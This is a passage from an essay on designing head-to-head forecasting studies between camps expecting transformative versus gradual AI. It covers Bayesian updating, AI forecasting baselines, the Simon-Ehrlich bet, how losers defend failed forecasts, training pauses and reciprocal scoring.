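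Each side should also write down beforehand how a loss would change its view. The team should ask for numbers, because a statement such as "we would take the result seriously" is useless. Suppose an advocate is 80% confident that her camp's forecasts will prove better, which is odds of 4 to 1. If her camp then loses by a Bayes factor of 5, her confidence should fall to about 44%. She may say it would fall only to 75%, because she doubts that the questions are independent or that the group represents her. That would treat a factor of 5 as if it were 1.3, and readers are entitled to know this before the result comes in. Advocates should answer separately for each topic, since a gradualist might accept that a loss on adoption, but not one on capability, would damage the view.

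### AI forecasters as a baseline

AI forecasting systems have become good enough to include. They are language models in software that divides a question into parts, searches the news for evidence and combines several probability estimates. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. In September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

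Neither result proves that AI is better than the best people. To compare superforecasters with newer systems, the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate from their 2024 forecasts, and it planned a new round for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely revised their answers, whereas discussion and revision are a normal part of their method. A Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the results. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), even a forecaster who works with Preseen, a leading AI forecasting company, described such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. Good Judgment points out that in Metaculus's stricter quarterly comparisons, the platform's professional forecasters had beaten the AIs by a large margin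 every time.

Copying is a more serious problem for a baseline. On ForecastBench, systems can see the market's current price for some questions. Good Judgment cites a finding that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated the benchmark's results in August and found that 442 forecasters had done worse than repeating the price, and that none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The team should therefore block the AI systems' access to prediction markets and publish no human forecasts until the systems have answered.

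AI systems are least proven as forecasters on the questions that matter most for this kind of study. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. An AI apparently did so in September. Some experts count these underestimates as one large miss, because AI capabilities advance together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a historical rate works badly for forecasting AI. AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier.

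Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that having AI play the two camps, instead of recruiting people, doesn't work. When they ask a system to adopt the fast-timelines view, it raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what the view implies. A study run this way would compare a high set of numbers with a low set, and the winner would depend on the pace of progress.

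AI forecasts are still worth including as a neutral baseline, especially for questions about adoption and economic data. The team should collect them from several systems on the same day the human participants make their forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a partial example. It shows the forecasts and reasoning of three AI systems beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, but its experts covered only six main events. The forecasts were also made on different dates, so differences between them may partly reflect later news.

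The systems can also help the drafters find ambiguous questions in the pilot. When Alexander asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, one system gave 7% and another 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording was interpreted. If several systems disagree widely about a candidate question, the drafters should check whether its wording caused the disagreement. The first of those forecasts cost $8, and at that price running three systems on all 80 candidates would cost about $1,900. The team should keep the forecasts from the January 2027 versions as the fixed baseline and add forecasts from newer versions only at the scheduled updates, when the human participants can also revise theirs.

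## What a better record does and does not establish

Suppose a head-to-head study finds a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of the transformative side. A reader who concludes from this that AI will transform the world by 2040 has accepted three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The transformative side's members forecast better | Enough independent questions, chosen fairly, and a lead that returns in a later period |
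| Their worldview is nearer the truth than the gradual view | Forecasts that follow from the worldview, and no better explanation for the lead, such as practice or effort |
| The worldview's long-run claims are true | Evidence on every part of the worldview that those claims depend on |

### From better forecasters to a truer worldview

People can forecast well for reasons that have nothing to do with their worldview, such as following the news more closely or having more practice with probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks the transformative side has an 80% chance of being the better forecasters if its worldview is nearer the truth, and a 40% chance if the gradual view is. Learning for certain that they are the better forecasters only doubles the odds in favour of their worldview, because 0.8/0.4 = 2. A reader who started at even odds should end at 67%. A larger study can't raise that figure,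 even if it produces a Bayes factor of 1,000 between the two sets of forecasts, but matching the camps for skill and effort can. If matching lowers the 40% to 10%, the same result multiplies the odds by 8.

Identical forecasts can also come from opposite beliefs. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, imagine two people in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of being a nuclear power within ten years. One thought the state had only a 20% chance of surviving, but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other swapped the two numbers. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both earn the same score, although one badly misjudged the country's stability and the other its weapons programme. Researchers can tell them apart only by asking for both probabilities.

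If the camp that expects AI to be transformative does just as well on questions about inflation and elections, its members are probably good forecasters in general, and their view of AI explains less of their lead. Researchers could also give skilled forecasters with no stake in the debate a written account of each worldview and ask what it implies for each question. If the forecasts derived this way show the same lead, the worldview probably contributed to it.

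### Why evidence of speed can't settle impact

Even a reader who accepts that the transformative side is right about AI progress still has to work out what effects that progress will have. Suppose the reader starts with the probabilities below, where "large impact" means that AI transforms the economy by 2040, and the study then produces a Bayes factor of 5 in favor of fast progress.

| Hypothesis | Before | After |
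|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, large impact | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fast progress, small impact | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Slow progress, large impact | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Slow progress, small impact | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Large impact in total | 0.35 | 0.52 |

To get the second column, the reader multiplies both "fast" rows by 5, which gives 1.50 and 1.00, and leaves the "slow" rows at 0.05 and 0.45. The four numbers add up to 3.00, so dividing each by 3 turns them back into probabilities.

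More evidence of the same kind has less and less effect. With these starting beliefs,

P(large impact) = 0.10 + 0.50 × P(fast progress)

A Bayes factor of 20 would raise the probability of large impact to 0.58. Even complete certainty that progress will be fast would raise it only to 0.60, because evidence about speed doesn't change the 3 to 2 ratio of large to small impact within the "fast" rows. Raising it further requires evidence about the effects of fast progress, such as productivity at the firms that adopted AI first. If fast progress were certain and such evidence favoured large impact by a factor of 3, the probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.82.

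The ceiling depends on the reader. The median economist in the 2026 survey expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s even with rapid AI progress, and a reader who shares that view would have a ceiling well below 0.60. Two readers can therefore accept the same result, update correctly, and still disagree about the economy.

The ceiling also depends on how finely the reader divides the hypotheses. "Fast" might combine a 35% chance of merely fast progress, which would have a large impact half the time, with a 15% chance of extremely fast progress, which would have a large impact five times out of six. The total probability of fast progress with a large impact is still 0.30. But if the evidence shows that progress is extremely fast, the probability of a large impact rises to 0.83. The transformative side can fairly make this argument, provided it specified in advance what speed counts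 as extremely fast.

### Whether accuracy lasts

A good record would count for more if people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over twenty. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, but nobody can score those beliefs yet. Testing whether short-run accuracy extends to long-range forecasts requires old forecasts with clear questions, which are rare. Open Philanthropy notes that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to assess and the data needed to check them may no longer exist.

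Tetlock's old files contained some exceptions. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked specialists and other well-educated people to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and in 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change. All these forecasts had resolved by 2022.

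| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Others' average Brier score | Added error per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than other forecasters, even on forecasts 25 years ahead. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, so their lead did not come just from raising more alarms. Specialists in borders had no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues think the difference may be because the engineering of a bomb follows well-understood principles, while the politics of secession does not. If so, a forecasting record on computing power might hold up better over time than one on how society responds to AI.

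This evidence is encouraging but thin. Participants judged about one country a minute, and 65% of their answers were zero. The main test treated 126 averages as separate observations, but they came from 42 questions at three overlapping horizons. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year.

The same study shows how a record can fail to help on the biggest questions. In 1997, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

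| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far, because there was no nuclear war. But on average they gave a 0.89 probability of no war over 25 years, and the others gave 0.82, so that outcome favours the specialists by a factor of only about 1.1. A war would have favoured the others by a factor of 1.6. With only one outcome to judge by, nobody knows whether the specialists understood the danger or were lucky. The two groups also nearly agree about 2047 and 2097, so choosing the better forecasters barely changes the forecast for those years.

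AI forecasts can have the opposite problem, because people who disagree about 2100 may find little evidence before 2030 that would change their minds. In Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 study of AI risk, worried participants and sceptics began about 25 percentage points apart. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that learning the answer to the best short-run question would close only about one of those points on average. The groups' forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer, with the worried participants giving a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics giving 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, so forecasts for the next few years are a poor test of whether the danger exists.

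### How the dates decided a famous bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet to test their rival worldviews. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make raw materials scarce. Simon expected people to respond to high prices by using less, finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. If the inflation-adjusted price rose, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich's side would pay. All five metals fell. According to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*, the basket's real price dropped by 36%, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. (This is more than 36% of $1,000 because he paid in 1990 dollars, which were worth less.)

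Many people took Simon's win in his bet with Ehrlich over metal prices as proof that technology overcomes scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for every starting year from 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Human Progress, which favours Simon, then measured prices by the hours a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the metals, and Simon came out ahead.

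| Analysis | Periods replayed | Share Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, prices adjusted for inflation | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | 38.4% |
| The same | 84 twenty-five-year periods | 40.5% |
| Human Progress, prices in hours of work | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | 54.2% |
| The same, without war years | 73 ten-year periods | 69.9% |

The last row comes from a clause in the contract that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when the bet ended. Human Progress counts the War on Terror as a war, which removes many periods that ended during the commodity boom of the 2000s. By its own figures, Ehrlich would have won about three quarters of the 37 periods removed, so an apparently minor cancellation rule can change the result a good deal.

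These percentages are all less reliable than they look because the periods overlap. The 99 ten-year periods cover little more than ten separate decades. Even if each side had an equal chance in every decade, one of them would win at least six out of ten about 75% of the time. So Kiel and colleagues convincingly show that Simon's victory proved little, but their claim that Ehrlich would have won "by a wide margin" is much weaker.

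A longer bet would not necessarily have given a clearer answer. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes an analysis by Hannah Ritchie, who found that the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. She took this as support for Simon because producing more hadn't made the metals scarce. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that if the bet had begun in 1900, Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years, until China's industrialisation and later the war in Ukraine pushed prices up.

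The two men never agreed on a rematch. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered a new bet on different indicators, but Simon rejected it because he preferred measures of human welfare. Kirchner reports that later checks found mixed results on Ehrlich and Schneider's list and large improvements on Simon's. By one such check, quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Simon would have lost only on skin cancer rates. Each man had chosen the indicators that mattered under his own theory, much as the transformative side now points to AI capabilities and the gradual side to the economy.

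The result of a two-year study of AI can depend on when the study ends. *AI 2027* was behind schedule when its authors graded it in February 2026 but ahead of schedule by their November estimate. Researchers could reduce this effect by starting a new set of questions every six months and reporting each set separately. Several sets would show whether a lead lasts, but they would all still come from one period in the history of AI.

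### How people respond to losing

Bets also rarely change the loser's mind. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock listed the ways experts defended their views after their forecasts failed. The right-hand column gives invented examples from the AI debate.

| Defence | How it might sound |
|---|---|
| The forecast's conditions never held | "We assumed that companies would keep building at full speed." |
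| Something outside the theory interfered | "A war cut off the supply of chips." |
| It almost happened | "They were one breakthrough away." |
| Only the timing was wrong | "It will be 2030 instead of 2027." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Technology is too chaotic for this test to mean anything." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "It's safer to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it." |
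| Something unlikely happened | "We said 90%, and the other 10% came up." |

Any of these defences can be true, but experts use them selectively. Experts whose forecasts had failed found them more persuasive than experts whose forecasts had come true, even though the second group could equally have said that they were nearly wrong.

If forecasters gave probabilities for several dates, a reader can test the timing defence by calculating how much a missed date should change the later probabilities. Suppose someone gave a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and it doesn't happen by the end of 2027. The original forecast put 50 percentage points on outcomes after 2027, including never, and 30 of those points fall before the end of 2030. The chance of reaching the milestone by then should therefore drop to 60%. A forecaster who still says 80% needs to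 point to new evidence.

Scientists behave much the same way, even when they help design the test. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain plays a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly a network is connected, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on the experiments and each theory's predictions. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images.

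Both theories got some predictions right and failed on important ones. The researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, or the general burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Neither side conceded, but the experiment was useful to readers who had no theory to defend, because they could compare the results with predictions the supporters had already approved.

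Tetlock and colleagues suggest having outside reviewers grade how each side responds to the results. A side gets a poor mark if it explains away a bad result without offering anything testable, and a better one if its explanation leads to a new prediction. For example, if AI adoption rises faster than the gradual side forecast, its members may say that most of the new users hardly use it. They should then have to forecast the share of working hours spent using AI in the next survey. This limits how often a side can use the same excuse, though it doesn't force anyone to concede.

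### When developers or governments intervene

The most reasonable excuse for a failed forecast of rapid AI progress is that someone deliberately slowed development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training that August, and Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. If pauses like these become longer and AI misses a milestone, the miss won't show that the gradual view was right, because it will be weak evidence of how fast AI would have advanced without the pauses.

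The example below shows how far a score can mislead when it ignores the pause.

| | Transformative side | Gradual side |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a year-long pause | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone without a pause | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone with a pause | 20% | 10% |
| Overall chance of the milestone | 55% | 19% |

If developers pause for a year and the milestone doesn't arrive, scoring only the overall forecasts would favour the gradual side by a factor of 0.81/0.45 = 1.8. But the transformative side assigned a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% to a pause followed by a miss, while the gradual side assigned it 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The full record therefore favours the transformative side by a factor of about 2.7.

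The gradual side can reasonably reply that its theory is that safety concerns and institutions slow technology down, and a pause for safety seems to be an example of this. It can claim credit if it forecast the pause. Otherwise it is explaining the event after the fact, as the transformative side would be if it blamed a two-week pause for a milestone that came a year late. Forecasters should therefore state which policies they assume, give a separate probability for any pause, and estimate how much delay it would cause. The AI Futures Project does the first of these in its newer forecasts, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

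Forecasts can also change what people do. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile. If governments share that fear and work harder to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, the people who gave the warning may score worse. Likewise, someone who warns of an AI disaster and persuades a company to prevent it will look too pessimistic.

Conditional forecasts don't fully solve this because, like the economists' growth scenarios, they don't isolate cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Reciprocal Scoring* using COVID-19 mask mandates. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one.

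The same could happen with an AI pause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is highly dangerous, and a pause has a 60% chance of happening if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. Without a pause, the risk of disaster is 10% if AI is highly dangerous and 0.5% if it isn't, and a pause halves both figures. An accurate forecaster would give disaster a 3.8% chance with a pause and only a 1.4% chance without one, because a pause is much more likely if AI is highly dangerous. A reader who compared those two numbers would wrongly conclude that pausing makes disaster more likely.

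To separate a policy's effect from the reasons for adopting it, Karger and colleagues ask what would happen if the policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. But at most one of the two worlds, with the policy or without it, will exist, so nobody can score the comparison against reality.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring can reward effort on questions like this, and on questions that will resolve too late to be useful. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the intuition that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

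Karger and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. They asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than a month ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes, a second for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by random draw. The table shows each group's median error relative to the average in the third group, so lower numbers are better.

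| Reward | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring on central forecasts and slightly worse on the full range, and both beat the random draw. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but not that it works over decades, because the participants could look up recent figures and expect the superforecasters to do the same.

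In the second study, two independent teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020, made in early August of that year, was 280,000, far below the actual number of about 379,000.

This supports the main objection to reciprocal scoring, that it rewards agreement whether or not the agreed answer is true. Karger and colleagues' own model shows why. A forecaster in the model cares partly about the truth, with weight α, and partly about the prize for matching others, with weight π. The best answer is then

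forecast = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate matches the one they expect from others, and reporting it honestly is the best strategy. The two estimates also match if everyone shares a bias, but then the whole group is wrong. If a forecaster believes the others are biased, the prize for matching them pulls the forecast towards what they see as the others' mistake. For example, someone who gives a transformed economy a 40% chance, expects the others to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should report 17.5%.

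People may also settle on an answer that takes little work. If three forecasters must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only by agreeing, they can all say zero. Karger and colleagues show that a single participant known to be diligent prevents this, as long as the others expect careful work to lead to the same answer. They also recommend large teams, so that private information doesn't stay private. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Still, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 tournament admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the difference averaged only 15%.

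The objection is especially serious for rival worldviews on AI, because the transformative side believes that most skilled forecasters underestimate AI, as the superforecasters in the XPT did. Under reciprocal scoring, people on that side would score better by copying the underestimate than by giving their own forecasts. If they had to predict the gradual side's median, their answers would show only how well they understood their opponents.

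A better use is to have both camps predict how a fixed panel's opinion will change. For instance, a study could ask the panel in 2027 and again in 2030 how likely the economy is to be transformed by 2040. In 2027, participants would forecast the panel's median answer in 2030. If the median starts at 10%, someone who expects transformation might predict a rise to 30% as evidence arrives, while someone who expects gradual change might predict 8%. Both forecasts can be scored in 2030, ten years before the 2040 deadline.
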